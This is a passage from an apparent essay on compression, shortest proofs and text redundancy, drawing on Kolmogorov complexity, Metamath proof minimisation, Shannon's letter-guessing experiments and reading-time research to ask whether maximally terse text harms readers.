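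A lack of computing time also limits how far knowledge can replace explanation. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies epiplexity to markets, considers a learner that watches a simulator's output. If the learner receives the simulator's code, the epiplexity of the output given that code can collapse, but it need not if the learner lacks the time to run the code. Similarly, a person who knows rule 54 by heart can't tell at a glance where two gliders will be after 48 steps.

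Epiplexity also depends on the order of the data. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on chess games written with the final position either after the moves or before them. Working out the final position from the moves is much easier than recovering the moves from the position. When the position came first, the networks made worse predictions, but the estimated epiplexity was higher. These networks later did about as well as the others on chess puzzles and better at judging which side was ahead. K is nearly the same for both versions, because a short program can swap the two parts.

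Web text had more epiplexity than chess games, and chess games had more than small images, whose information was over 99 per cent random. A high value shows only that there is a lot to learn, which Finzi and colleagues warn may be irrelevant to a particular task. The measure is also hard to use during training. To optimize it directly, a network would need a signal that takes little compute to calculate for each batch of data, and according to *Compositional Objectives* (2026), neither estimate naturally provides one.

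### Regularities and accidental detail

Algorithmic information theory has an older way to separate structure from noise in a single object x, with no limit on computing time. It uses a two-part code. The first part describes a set that contains x, and the second identifies x within that set.

Suppose a string consists of 1,000 coin tosses followed by 1,000 zeros, similar to an example that Vereshchagin and Shen use. Suppose also that it takes 30 bits to describe the set of all 2,000-bit strings, and 50 bits to describe the set of those that end in 1,000 zeros. Picking the string out of the larger set takes another 2,000 bits, for a total of 2,030. Picking it out of the smaller set takes another 1,000, for a total of 1,050, which is about as low as possible.

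Kolmogorov's structure function shows this trade-off for every length of the first part. Its value h_x(α) is the logarithm of the size of the smallest set that contains x and can be described in at most α bits. In the example, it is 2,000 at α = 30 and drops to 1,000 at α = 50. After that, a longer description can only narrow the set by copying out coin tosses. A description of 150 bits can include the first 100 tosses, which lowers h_x to 900, so the two parts still total 1,050 bits. The point where the total first reaches its minimum therefore separates the string's regularities from its accidental detail.

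For scientific data, the first part might be a theory. *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection* gives the example of observations of heavenly bodies. The law of gravity would go in the first part and the details of the observations in the second.

When the total length is minimal, the first part, which describes the regularities, is incompressible too, so it looks as random as the accidental part and is no easier to read. Suppose the first part has i bits, the second has j bits, and i + j exceeds K(x) by at most 100. If a program m bits shorter than the first part could print the set, it could replace that part and reduce the total by m. The total can't be less than K(x) by more than a small overhead, so m can be at most about 100 plus that overhead.

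A theory that takes 100,000 bits to state in its shortest form would look almost like coin tosses in that form, even though every bit helped describe a regularity. Choosing the simplest theory and removing the noise from the data therefore doesn't produce a readable account. This doesn't matter for a description as short as 50 bits.

Some strings don't divide in this way. *Algorithmic Statistics* describes rare objects for which the simplest adequate model is at least as complex as the object itself. Vereshchagin and Shen prove that such strings are also very deep, meaning that all their short programs take an enormous time to run. The time scale in that proof grows faster than any computable function, so the result has little bearing on texts that people could produce. Vereshchagin and Shen treat whether such strings occur in the real world as a philosophical question.

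### Simple concepts and terse texts

There is good psychological evidence that people find simple things easier to learn, which seems to favour short descriptions. In the best-known experiment, reported in *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* (2000), the psychologist Jacob Feldman studied why some categories are harder to learn than others, using categories that a logical rule can define.

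The objects differed in three or four features, each with two values. Two to four of the objects belonged to the category or, in some versions, were the only ones that did not. This gave 41 logically distinct types of category, far more than earlier studies had covered. Participants saw the objects sorted into members and non-members, then classified them one at a time. Feldman measured each category's complexity by the length of its shortest logical formula, counting every mention of a feature.

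Suppose objects can be large or small, dark or light, and round or square, which gives eight possible objects, and four of them belong to a category. If those four are the large ones, the shortest formula for the category is "large," which contains one feature word. "Large and dark, or small and light" contains four. In the most complex category of this size, changing any single feature of an object moves it in or out of the category, and the shortest formula contains ten. Across all the types of category, Feldman found that the difficulty of learning rose in proportion to the length of the shortest formula.

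In *Simplicity: a unifying principle in cognitive science?* (2003), Nick Chater and Paul Vitányi propose that much of perception, learning and reasoning is a search for the simplest explanation of the available information, meaning the one with the shortest code.

Neither work shows that people find the shortest text easiest to read. Feldman's participants looked at sorted objects rather than reading the formulas. With three features, they saw eight objects whether the formula had one mention of a feature or ten, so the amount of material stayed the same while its regularity varied. The result is about which categories people learn easily, and it supports choosing a theory with a short description.

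Chater and Vitányi's proposal is also about the code that a mind finds for what it perceives. A mind can find a shorter code only if the material has redundancy to remove, and a text that a writer has compressed to the minimum has none left for a reader who shares the writer's knowledge. To test whether such a text is harder to read, an experimenter would have to keep the content fixed and vary only how fully it is written out.

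## Whether shortest proofs are incompressible too

An AI system that worked only on mathematics would mostly give people proofs, so it matters whether the shortest proofs are incompressible, as the shortest descriptions are. At first sight they seem to be, because a formal proof is a string of symbols that a computer can check step by step, and a shortest proof has no unnecessary steps.

The argument for programs does not work for proofs, because it needs a wrapper that unpacks a compressed program and runs the result. A proof checker has no instruction for unpacking a compressed proof. It accepts a string only if every step follows the rules, so it would reject a short program that prints a proof, even though that program describes the proof completely. A shortest proof can therefore have a much shorter description that is not itself a proof.

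### Compressing a proof by searching for it

Lacerda (2014), in *Upper-Bounding Proof Length with the Busy Beaver*, describes a program called a theorem pump. Given a statement T, it goes through all possible proofs in order of length and stops at the first one that proves T. If T is a theorem, the output is a shortest proof of it, π. The search program S and the statement T together are therefore a description of π:

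K(π) ≤ |T| + |S|

Suppose that T takes 1,000 bits to state, the search program takes 10,000 and the shortest proof has a billion. Then 11,000 bits are enough to print the whole proof, which is a compression of about 90,000 to one. (Lacerda leaves out a small logarithmic term, which here would be about 20 bits. The machine needs it to tell where one part ends and the other begins.)

Lacerda used the inequality as a step toward an upper limit on the length of a shortest proof. The Busy Beaver function gives the largest number that any program of a given length can print before it stops. Since a program of at most |T| + |S| bits prints the shortest proof, the function's value for that many bits limits the proof's length. But no program can calculate the Busy Beaver function in general, so the limit is of little practical use.

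Some theorems have shortest proofs that are enormously longer than their statements. Suppose a computable rule, such as "at most 2^n bits for a theorem of n bits", limited the length of every shortest proof in arithmetic. A program could then decide whether any statement was a theorem by checking every proof up to the limit. Logicians showed in the 1930s that no program can do this, so for any such rule, some theorems have shortest proofs that exceed the limit, and these are also the most compressible of the shortest proofs.

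Lacerda's bound has a counterpart in the other direction. K(π) can fall below K(T) only by a constant, because anyone who has π can run the checker and read off T. Starting the search from the shortest program for T, instead of from T itself, gives K(π) ≤ K(T) + c. So the shortest proof the search finds has about as much information as its theorem, however long the proof is. For a reader who has the theorem and unlimited time, everything else in the proof is buried redundancy, in Bennett's sense. In the example, recovering it could mean checking about 2^1,000,000,000 strings.

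The bound does not rule out incompressibility for shorter proofs. With the same search program, a 10,000-bit proof of a 1,000-bit theorem could be incompressible. The search also finds only one shortest proof, and specifying any other takes extra bits. Discher (2022) points out in *My contribution to Metamath's mmsolitaire project* that if a proof uses a conclusion m times, and that conclusion has n equally short proofs, there are n^m ways to fill them in. With two choices at each of 100 places, picking out one version takes 100 bits, which may look random but record only arbitrary choices.

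### What a fast reader cannot predict

The billion-bit proof is compressible only for someone who can carry out the search. Krajíček (2021), in *Information in propositional proofs and algorithmic proof search*, defines a measure that charges for the time. It applies to tautologies, which are statements such as "p or not p" that are true whichever of their letters stand for truths. A proof system P is any fast procedure that turns valid proofs into the tautologies they prove. The information efficiency of a tautology τ in P is

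i_P(τ) = the smallest value of Kt(w|τ), over all P-proofs w of τ,

where Kt is the measure from the last section that adds the logarithm of the running time to a program's length. Here the program receives τ for free. The minimum covers all proofs of τ, long and short, so every proof of τ has a Kt of at least i_P(τ) for someone who already knows the statement.

Krajíček shows that i_P determines roughly how long it takes to find a proof. Suppose an algorithm of |A| bits finds a proof of τ in t steps. The algorithm is then a description of that proof, so i_P(τ) is at most |A| + log₂ t, and t must be at least about 2^(i_P(τ) − |A|). If i_P(τ) is 10,100, an algorithm of 10,000 bits needs at least about 2^100 (roughly 10^30) steps. Conversely, the kind of search described for Kt finds a proof in at most 2^(c·i_P(τ)) steps, where c is a constant.

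Under standard assumptions in cryptography, a tautology can have a short proof and still have a high i_P, and Krajíček gives a way to construct examples. Take a one-way function h that scrambles strings of n bits and never sends two inputs to the same output. A suitable h has a "hard bit", a single bit about the input that no fast algorithm can guess from the output much better than by tossing a coin. Now choose an output b for which the statement "if h(x) = b, then the hard bit of x is 1" is true.

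A short proof begins by writing down the input a for which h(a) = b. It then shows that x must be a, which requires P to have a short proof that h never sends two inputs to the same output. The hard bit of a is then easy to calculate. If such proofs always had a low i_P, a fast search for a proof that the hard bit is 1 or a proof that it is 0 would find one of them. This would reveal the hard bit, which is assumed to be impossible. For nearly every b, i_P therefore grows faster than log n. If h is secure even against algorithms that run for 2^(n^ε) steps, for some ε above zero, i_P grows at least as fast as some fixed power of n.

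The only part of this proof that is hard to predict is a. Like the seed of a pseudorandom generator, a can be very short compared with the text that a fast program produces from it. A high i_P guarantees that the proof contains a certain amount of information that a fast reader can't work out from the theorem, but it doesn't make the proof incompressible.

A large i_P need not mean that the proof contains anything random. A truth table proves a tautology by checking every combination of true and false. With 100 letters the table has 2^100 rows, so i_P is at least 100 for this method because the table takes so long to write, although a few lines of code could generate it. A proof can also look random only because its theorem does. If ρ is a long random formula, "ρ or not ρ" is a random-looking tautology, and in some systems the statement is its own proof. A reader who already has the statement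 learns almost nothing from that proof, and i_P is small.

Many automatic solvers use a proof system called resolution. If P ≠ NP, some tautologies have short resolution proofs that no algorithm can find quickly. Some such assumption is needed, since proving this without one would itself prove P ≠ NP.

### Lemmas and the length of the shortest proof

Wolfram Science's *Proof lengths in logic* notes that the exact length of the shortest proof depends on the proof system. The most important difference between systems is whether a proof can establish a general lemma once and reuse it.

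In a long row of dominoes numbered from 0, domino 0 falls, and if any domino falls, so does the next one. Without lemmas, the only way to prove that domino 1,024 falls is to prove that domino 1 falls, then domino 2, and so on, applying the same rule 1,024 times. This is the shortest proof available, and it consists almost entirely of repetition.

We can use lemmas instead. Applying the rule twice proves the first one, that if domino n falls, domino n + 2 falls. Using that lemma twice takes us from n to n + 4, and using the new lemma twice takes us to n + 8. The tenth lemma covers 1,024 dominoes, so applying it to domino 0 proves that domino 1,024 falls. The whole proof takes 21 applications instead of 1,024. For domino 1,048,576, it takes 41 instead of more than a million.

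The shorter proof still has a pattern, because every lemma follows from the previous one in the same way. A system with mathematical induction can exploit that pattern too, and prove in one go that every domino falls. In each system, a shortest proof can keep any regularity that the system cannot exploit.

Logicians call the rule that allows lemmas the cut rule. Gerhard Gentzen showed in the 1930s how to convert any proof in first-order logic into one without cuts, but the result can be vastly longer. George Boolos's *Don't Eliminate Cut* (1984) gives an inference that has a proof of about a page in an ordinary system, but whose shortest proof by a cut-free method has more than 10^38 symbols. Tree-like resolution has a similar restriction, since a proof must derive an intermediate result again each time it uses it. For some families of tautologies, this makes the shortest proof exponentially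 longer.

Stronger axioms can shorten proofs even more. In 1936 Kurt Gödel announced that, for any computable function chosen in advance, moving to a stronger logical system shortens the proofs of some theorems by more than that function, even though the weaker system could already prove them. These savings come from new means of proof, whereas a lemma only avoids repeating an argument that the system already allowed.

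Krajíček describes implicit proof systems, which come close to having the wrapper that proof checkers lack. In these systems, a proof has two parts. The first is a small circuit that can compute any chosen bit of an ordinary proof, which may be exponentially longer than the circuit. The second is a proof that the circuit's output is a valid proof. Without the second part, the checker would have to write out the long proof to verify it. A mathematician could therefore replace a long proof with a short description of it, but would also have to prove that the description produces a valid proof.

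### Proofs that people have tried to minimize

Logic has a notation in which proofs are extremely short. It uses condensed detachment, a rule that Carew Meredith introduced in the 1950s and that is also the basis of the proof language Metamath, as *Generating Theorems by Generating Proof Structures (Extended Version)* (2026) explains. The ordinary rule of detachment, also called modus ponens, takes "if A then B" and A and concludes B. The condensed version also works out which formulas to substitute for the letters, so the writer doesn't have to give any formulas at all. A proof consists only of the letter D, for the rule, and numbers for the axioms. The first two axioms in the usual list are

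1. p → (q → p)
2. (p → (q → r)) → ((p → q) → (p → r))

The string `DD211` is a proof of p → p. It tells the checker to apply the rule to axioms 2 and 1, and then to apply it to the result and axiom 1. A textbook would write out the same proof in five lines:

1. (p → ((q → p) → p)) → ((p → (q → p)) → (p → p)), from axiom 2
2. p → ((q → p) → p), from axiom 1
3. (p → (q → p)) → (p → p), from lines 1 and 2
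4. p → (q → p), from axiom 1
5. p → p, from lines 3 and 4

Every formula in the longer version is redundant for the checker, which can reconstruct it from the five characters.

Volunteers maintain a list of the shortest known proofs in this notation for 196 theorems, most of them from Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. One entry is `DD2D1DD22D11DD2D112`, which proves that the order of two assumptions doesn't matter: (p → (q → r)) → (q → (p → r)). It has 19 steps, one per character. Discher searched all proofs of up to 29 steps by computer, so this one must be minimal. It still repeats one small piece, `D11`. Naming that piece would cut the string to 15 characters, but the definition would add three characters plus the name itself, so naming it would save almost nothing.

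Repetition matters more in long proofs. In 2022 Discher shortened 17 entries on the list, including a proof that "if and only if" is associative, which went from 2,127 steps to 1,883. The shortened proof contains 940 smaller proofs, not counting single axioms, but Discher found only 222 different ones among them, so more than three quarters are repeats.

We could save roughly 40 per cent of the space by writing out each different subproof where it first occurs and referring back to it afterwards. That leaves 223 uses of D and 224 other entries, each of which is an axiom or a reference. One bit per entry can mark whether it is a D, and eight more bits can identify each of the others, for a total of about 2,240 bits. The original string takes 3,766 bits at two bits per character. The 2,240 bits don't include the decoder, which the whole list could share.

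Nobody knows whether 1,883 steps is the minimum. *Another contribution to Metamath's mmsolitaire project* made further changes to the list in June 2024. Proving that a proof is minimal requires ruling out every shorter one, and the number of formulas to check roughly triples with every two additional steps. *An exhaustive generator for the mmsolitaire project* reports a complete search of subproofs of up to 33 steps. According to the page for xamidi's search program, *pmGenerator*, filtering the results at 33 steps alone took about 110,000 core-hours, or more than 12 years on a single processor core.

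The gap between the shortest known proofs and the proven limits can be wide. Discher (2026), in *Application for a Computing Time Project on the RWTH Compute Cluster*, reports on a challenge to derive propositional logic from single axioms in as few steps as possible. In a year, the total for all the proofs fell from 22,561 steps to 18,547. The best proven lower bound is 3,913, and only sixteen of the proofs are certain to be minimal. The proofs that automatic solvers normally produce also come with no guarantee of being close to the minimum, so Sidorov, van der Linden and colleagues, in *How to Discover Short, Shorter, and the Shortest Proofs of Unsatisfiability*, developed a search for the shortest resolution proofs.

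### What human lemmas save

Metamath's main database has about 44,000 theorems, which its authors have organized with lemmas they chose. Wernhard and Zombori (2025), in *Mathematical Knowledge Bases as Grammar-Compressed Proof Terms*, treat the database as a compressed text in which each lemma stands for a longer proof. They measure a proof's size by drawing it as a tree and counting the connections, two for each use of condensed detachment. Among the 27,233 theorems they studied, the median proof would have a size of about 3 × 10^54 if someone replaced every lemma by its proof, down to the axioms.

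Wernhard and Zombori then took 17 theorems whose full proofs a computer could expand and compress in under a minute, and compared several ways of writing them:

| Way of writing the 17 proofs | Total size |
|---|---|
| No lemmas | 5 × 10^22 |
| Identical subproofs written only once | 21,472 |
| Lemmas that a program found in the expanded proofs | 3,017 |
| The human authors' lemmas | 2,302 |
| The human authors' lemmas, compressed further by a program | 1,831 |

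The second line removes exact repetition, and the lines below it also use lemmas with gaps that can be filled differently each time. People reached a lower total than the program that started from scratch, but a program that started from their lemmas could still cut their total by 20 per cent. None of these totals has been proved minimal.

Some of the human lemmas don't save any space. In the larger set of 27,233 theorems, 12 per cent are cited in other proofs but still make the database longer than it would be without them. Another 10 per cent make no difference to the length, and Wernhard and Zombori suggest that these break up longer proofs. The database's editors also have priorities other than length. If a proof is shorter or clearer than another but needs more or stronger axioms, the Metamath Proof Explorer lists it only as an alternative.

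### A proof that nobody understands

The best-known complaint about an unreadable machine proof concerns a single axiom for Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not":

((a·b)·c)·(a·((a·c)·a)) = c

The dot can stand for "not both". Stephen Wolfram found in 2000 that all of Boolean algebra follows from this equation. *Short Single Axioms for Boolean Algebra* proves that no shorter equation in this operation would be enough. The proof that the equation works has 307 steps, and nobody has shown that a shorter proof is impossible.

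Wolfram writes in *Who Can Understand the Proof?* that nobody has made much progress in understanding the proof in a quarter of a century. He could not find most of its intermediate results in the mathematical literature, and one of them has 60 symbols. Much of the proof is devoted to showing that a·b = b·a, which takes 104 steps with lemmas. If every step has to use the original axiom directly, it takes 83,314 steps, many of them in long passages that repeatedly prove the same lemmas.

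The prover that Wolfram used often misses the shortest proof. When he generated thousands of results that follow from the axiom in two steps, the prover most often needed four. So a shorter proof may exist, but Wolfram's experiments give little reason to expect it to be easier to follow. The proof of a·b = b·a shrank to 51 lemmas when the prover was allowed to assume 49 lemmas that it uses in all its proofs of simple facts about the dot, yet Wolfram found it no easier to understand. Two extra assumptions cut the proof of another theorem from 56 steps to nine, and the individual steps were still "remarkably hard to follow". This is one person's judgement of a few proofs, but it suggests that unfamiliar intermediate results can be a bigger obstacle than length.

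For proofs, the first premise must therefore be narrowed to say that a shortest proof has no redundancy that its own proof system could use to shorten it. If the system allows lemmas, the proof contains no repeated argument that could be shortened by turning it into a lemma. Without lemmas, the shortest proof may be almost entirely repetition. Other patterns can remain in both cases, and a long enough proof of a short theorem is always highly compressible for a reader with unlimited time. When a designer rewards an AI system for short proofs, the choice of proof language therefore determines which kinds of redundancy the reward will remove.

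## What redundancy does for readers of ordinary prose

Knowing how much redundancy ordinary prose contains helps to test premise 3, that people need redundancy to read. Shannon's early figure of 50 per cent counted only patterns that extend up to about eight letters. Readers also use the grammar of a sentence and the subject of a paragraph, which tables of letter frequencies can't capture. Shannon therefore used a person to measure redundancy in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951).

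### Guessing the next letter

Anyone who speaks English knows a great deal about its statistics, mostly without being able to state them. Shannon drew on that knowledge by having someone guess an unfamiliar passage one letter at a time, with the space counted as a 27th letter. After a wrong guess, the guesser was told the right letter. In one passage, the guesser got 89 of 129 letters right. Most of the errors came at the beginnings of words and syllables, where more continuations are possible.

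Shannon then replaced each correctly guessed letter with a dash, so that THE ROOM WAS NOT VERY LIGHT became `----ROO------NOT-V-----I---`. This removed most of the letters but none of the information, because an identical twin of the guesser would make the same guesses and could use the dashes to restore the whole passage. The dashes mark the letters that were redundant for this reader.

To get a numerical result from the game, Shannon changed the rules so that the guesser kept trying until the letter was right. The main experiment used 100 samples from a biography of Thomas Jefferson. When the guesser could see the preceding 100 letters, the first guess was right in 80 of the 100 samples, and the second in another seven.

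These counts don't fix the entropy exactly. Take an alphabet of three letters and a perfect guesser who needs one guess 80 per cent of the time, two guesses 10 per cent of the time and three guesses 10 per cent of the time. Perhaps the candidates have probabilities of 80, 10 and 10 per cent at every point in the text, which gives an entropy of 0.92 bits per letter. Or perhaps the next letter is certain at 70 per cent of the points, and all three letters are equally likely at the rest. The guesser would have exactly the same record, but the entropy would be only 0.48 bits. Shannon proved that these two cases are the extremes. If qᵢ is the fraction of letters that take i guesses, the entropy H satisfies

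Σ i(qᵢ − qᵢ₊₁) log₂ i ≤ H ≤ Σ qᵢ log₂(1/qᵢ).

The upper limit holds for any guesser, while the lower one assumes a perfect guesser, though Shannon's rough calculations suggested it was loose enough to hold despite human mistakes. With 100 letters of context, the limits were 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter. Since 27 equally likely symbols would carry 4.75 bits each, between 73 and 87 per cent of the text was redundant. Shannon summarised this as about one bit per letter and roughly 75 per cent redundancy.

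This figure apparently rests on the guesses of one person, Shannon's wife. Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii (2019), in *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment*, repeated the experiment with 683 people, who made 172,954 predictions about sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. The researchers extrapolated to unlimited context and estimated 1.22 bits per letter, or 74 per cent redundancy.

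Language models do the same task, but they give a probability to every possible continuation, so researchers can calculate a description length directly. Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, measured 925 short stories this way. The average was about 3.7 bits per token (a word or piece of a word), which at three to four letters per token is 0.9 to 1.2 bits per letter. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, also got results within Shannon's limits at 100 characters of context. The figure for web pages kept falling slowly as the context grew to about 10,000 characters. Some of the redundancy in a long document therefore comes from passages several pages back, and it isn't clear how much of that a person could use.

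The amount of redundancy also varies from reader to reader. In *Entropy of Ukrainian*, Lavreniuk, Mudryi and Chaklosh (2026) ran Shannon's letter-guessing experiment with 184 volunteers. After discarding the worst 65 per cent of sessions, they reported an upper limit of 1.20 bits per letter, or 76 per cent redundancy. Discarding those sessions makes sense for measuring the language, because a bored guesser reveals little about Ukrainian, but it excludes most of the readers. With those sessions included, the estimate was 1.83 bits, or 64 per cent redundancy. The best language model needed about 0.72 bits per letter on the same sentences.

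A redundancy of 75 per cent doesn't mean that a writer can delete any three letters out of four. *What Good Is Orthographic Redundancy?* (Adams, 1980) describes a 1957 experiment in which people restored English passages almost perfectly after the experimenters had removed all the vowels and spaces. When the experimenters removed a similar proportion of letters at random, median accuracy fell below 20 per cent. Even the first task was a puzzle rather than ordinary reading. Guessing experiments show that people can predict much of a text, but not what they gain from being able to do so.

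### Errors that nobody notices

Redundancy helps readers spot and repair mistakes. Telegraph users gave up some of this protection to save money. In 1866 a transatlantic telegram cost $100 for twenty words, so publishers sold codebooks in which one word stood for a whole sentence. In a codebook from 1920, ENBET meant that the captain was insane.

Bellovin, in *Compression, Correction, Confidentiality, and Comprehension*, describes a wool dealer named Primrose whose private code used BAY to mean "I have bought". The telegraph company transmitted one dot too many, which turned the A into a U. Primrose's agent received BUY, took it for plain English and bought a large quantity of wool. Primrose lost $20,000 and then a lawsuit against the company in the US Supreme Court. If the telegram had contained the full sentence, a wrong letter would have given something like "I hive bought", which the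 agent could have corrected without thinking.

Compilers of later codebooks put some of the redundancy back. The Acme code of 1923 had 100,000 five-letter code words, and any two of them were supposed to differ in at least two letters, so a single wrong letter would produce a word that wasn't in the book. Choosing one of 100,000 words takes 16.6 bits and five letters can carry 23.5, so the compilers gave up about 29 per cent of the capacity for this protection. They also added check digits to numbers, because a reader can rarely tell from the rest of a message that 9,000 should have been 1,000.

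English spelling is even more redundant. Adams calculates that there are 475,254 strings of up to four letters, about three times the 150,000 entries in a college dictionary. If each entry were spelled with a random four-letter string, about one misprint in three would turn a word into another word.

Adams nevertheless doubts that error correction explains why redundant spelling is useful in print. Misprints are rare, and readers can look again or use grammar and meaning to catch many of them. Redundant letters can even waste the reader's attention, since seeing the u after a q doesn't help identify the word. But readers also skip or misread words, and redundancy helps them notice. It doesn't necessarily help them understand the text, just as a check digit helps catch errors in a number without explaining what the number means.

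### Predictable words and reading time

People read a word faster when they expect it. Nearly everyone who sees "The children went outside to" expects "play", and they spend less time on that word than after "My brother came inside to". Psychologists measure how unexpected a word is by its surprisal, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the reader gave it. A word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of one bit, and one with a probability of one in a thousand has about ten bits.

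In *The effect of word predictability on reading time is logarithmic*, Smith and Levy (2013) used eye-movement records from ten people who had each read about 51,500 words of British newspapers, and timings from 35 students who pressed a button to reveal each word of a text. They used a statistical model to estimate each word's probability from the words just before it, and controlled for the word's length and overall frequency. Reading time rose in proportion to surprisal, from words that were almost certain to words with a probability of one in a million. A drop in probability from one in 10 to one in 100 slowed readers as much as a drop from one in 100,000 to one in a million.

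Brothers and Kuperberg (2021) disagreed, finding that reading time followed the probability itself, so that differences between very unlikely words would hardly matter. But their sentences were specially written, and most later work has contradicted their result. FORRT's *Word predictability effects are linear, not logarithmic*, an entry in a database of replications, lists a 2026 eye-movement study that tried to reproduce the result and found a logarithmic relationship instead. Shain, Meister and colleagues, in *Large-scale evidence for logarithmic effects of word predictability on reading time* (2024), compared possible curves on six English datasets with over 2.2 million data points. A straight line in surprisal again best predicted the data they had held back. Surprisal also helps to predict reading times in Mandarin, according to *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal*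 (2026), which tested three collections of eye-movement data.

Predictability has a reliable but modest effect on reading time. In *Executive resources shape the impact of language predictability across the adult lifespan*, an increase of one standard deviation in surprisal raised reading time by about 2.1 per cent. The slowdown was smaller when participants had to do a memory task while they read, which suggests that readers need some spare attention to benefit from predictable text.

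Language models that predict text better don't necessarily model readers better. Shain and colleagues found that GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, predicted reading times better than GPT-3, which has over 1,000 times as many parameters. Description length measured with a very strong model may therefore be a poor guide to how much effort people put into reading.

### Does spreading information out save effort?

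These results suggest that redundancy makes a text slower to read, even though it makes each word easier. Suppose a message contains 100 bits that its reader could not have predicted. A writer might put it into 10 words of 10 bits each or 20 words of 5 bits each. The total surprisal is the same in both versions. Meister, Pimentel and colleagues (2021) point out in *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis* that if effort is proportional to surprisal, how the writer spreads the information doesn't change the total effort. Since each extra word also takes some time just to look at, the longer version is slower to read.

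The longer version can be easier only if effort rises faster than surprisal, so that very surprising words are disproportionately hard. Meister and colleagues express this as

effort = Σ sᵏ + cN,

where s is the surprisal of each word, N is the number of words and c is a fixed cost per word. If k is 1, effort is proportional to surprisal apart from the fixed cost. If k is greater than 1, dense passages carry a penalty. With c set at 25 for illustration, the message of 100 bits works out as follows:

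| Words | Bits per word | Effort if k = 1 | Effort if k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 350 | 1,250 |
| 20 | 5 | 600 | 1,000 |
| 40 | 2.5 | 1,100 | 1,250 |

When k is 1, the shortest version is always best, but when k is 2, the best version is longer than the shortest, so a writer can be too terse as well as too wordy.

The uniform information density hypothesis holds that people prefer language in which information arrives at an even rate, as they should if k is above 1. Studies of speakers give it reasonable support. For example, *Expect the Unexpected?* (2026) recounts that speakers are more likely to include the optional "that" ("she said that he left") when the clause after it is hard to predict. The extra word takes some of the surprise out of what follows. Grammar and discourse structure also affect where information falls, so real texts are far from perfectly even.

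The evidence from readers is weaker. Smith and Levy found no extra penalty on surprising words. Shain and colleagues found none overall, although a steeper curve fit better for one dataset and the two largest language models. Meister and colleagues found that reading times for whole sentences were compatible with a k of exactly 1 or slightly above 1. Their results for acceptability were clearer, as sentences with a more uneven spread of information tended to get lower ratings. There is little evidence on more complicated sentence structures. *Investigating the uniform information density hypothesis with complex nominal compounds* identifies only three earlier studies that had tested the hypothesis on comprehension.

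Reading times therefore give writers little reason to add words, but the people in these experiments were all reading ordinary prose. At one bit per letter, a five-letter word and the space after it carry about six bits. In an incompressible text that used the same 27 symbols, those six characters would carry 28.5 bits. Smith and Levy's curve stops at about 20 bits, and even their most surprising words came one at a time, among others that were easy to predict. Reading could become much harder, or break down, when every word is that surprising. Readers can at least slow down, but Smith and Levy suggest that speech could become incomprehensible if difficult material kept arriving faster than listeners could process it.

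### Memory, previews and signposts

Redundancy also helps readers remember what they read. In *Verbal Context and the Recall of Meaningful Material* (1950), George Miller and Jennifer Selfridge tested people's memory for lists of 10 to 50 words, ranging from random words to real prose. The intermediate lists were nonsense, but each word was a plausible continuation of the few words before it. People remembered more as the lists came closer to English. Nonsense with familiar short sequences was about as easy to remember as real prose, at least in the shorter lists. Part of the advantage of prose therefore comes from familiar word patterns, which a shortest description would remove wherever possible.

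Other experiments varied what people knew beforehand. John Bransford and Marcia Johnson, in *Contextual Prerequisites for Understanding* (1972), read people a vague passage about sorting things into groups and taking care not to do too many at once. Those who heard beforehand that it was about washing clothes recalled 5.8 of its 18 ideas on average. Those who never heard the topic recalled 2.8, and those who heard it only afterwards recalled 2.7. As with the chess games, the order hardly affects the length of the shortest program, but listeners recalled about twice as much when the topic came first as when it came last.

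Listeners in that experiment could hardly have worked out the topic for themselves. Most headings are more redundant, because a reader could make up a suitable one after finishing the section, but they still help. Robert Lorch, Elizabeth Lorch and Elliot Inman, in *Effects of Signaling Topic Structure on Text Recall* (1993), found that readers remembered a text's topics and their organization better when it had headings, an overview and a summary. Connectives such as "because" and "therefore" give similar help on a smaller scale. Liesbeth Degand and Ted Sanders, in *The Impact of Relational Markers on Expository Text Comprehension in L1 and L2* (2002), found that people answered questions about short explanatory texts better when the texts included such markers, in both their first and second languages.

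The broadest evidence comes from *A Meta-Analysis of How Signaling Affects Learning with Media* (2018), in which Sascha Schneider and colleagues combined 103 studies with about 12,000 participants. Signals raised scores by about half a standard deviation on tests of recall and about a third of a standard deviation on tests of applying what people had learned. Many of these signals were colours, arrows or highlighting in illustrated lessons, so the averages are only a rough guide to the effect of headings and connectives in plain prose.

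### When readers learn more from less

Some readers do better when a text leaves things out. Danielle McNamara and colleagues, in *Are Good Texts Always Better?* (1996), gave school students one of four versions of a text about heart disease. The most cohesive version had headings and topic sentences, and it spelled out how each sentence related to the one before. The least cohesive left readers to make these connections. Students who knew little about the subject learned more from the cohesive version. Students who already knew a fair amount did better with the least cohesive version on questions that required inference or problem solving, but not on tests of what the text said. McNamara and colleagues argue that the gaps made these students think, and that they knew enough to fill them.

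The finding doesn't hold for all knowledgeable readers. In *Reversing the Reverse Cohesion Effect* (2007), Tenaha O'Reilly and McNamara found that, among knowledgeable readers, only those with weaker reading skills gained from a less cohesive text. Skilled readers did better with the cohesive one. Presumably they were already thinking about how the ideas fitted together and didn't need gaps to make them do it.

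Repetition can also get in the way, which researchers on instruction call the redundancy effect. Paul Chandler and John Sweller demonstrated it in *Cognitive Load Theory and the Format of Instruction* (1991). One of their lessons used a diagram of how blood flows through the heart, lungs and body, and some students also received text describing the same flow. Students who had only the diagram learned more. Chandler and Sweller argue that students who got both used some of their limited working memory to check one against the other. The effect depends on whether a student can understand the diagram alone, because otherwise the text isn't redundant.

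In *A Comparison of Texts and Their Summaries* (1980), Lynne Reder and John Anderson compared textbook chapters with summaries about one fifth as long. Students who studied the summaries did better on questions about the main points. This is good evidence against padding, but not for compressing text in the information-theoretic sense. The summaries left out examples and supporting detail but were still in ordinary English, so their spelling and grammar were presumably about as redundant as the chapters'.

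Even harmless padding takes time. Adults read non-fiction at roughly 240 words a minute, so 500 unnecessary words take each reader about two minutes. For a report with 1,000 readers, that adds up to about 35 hours.

### "Need" or "usually benefit from"

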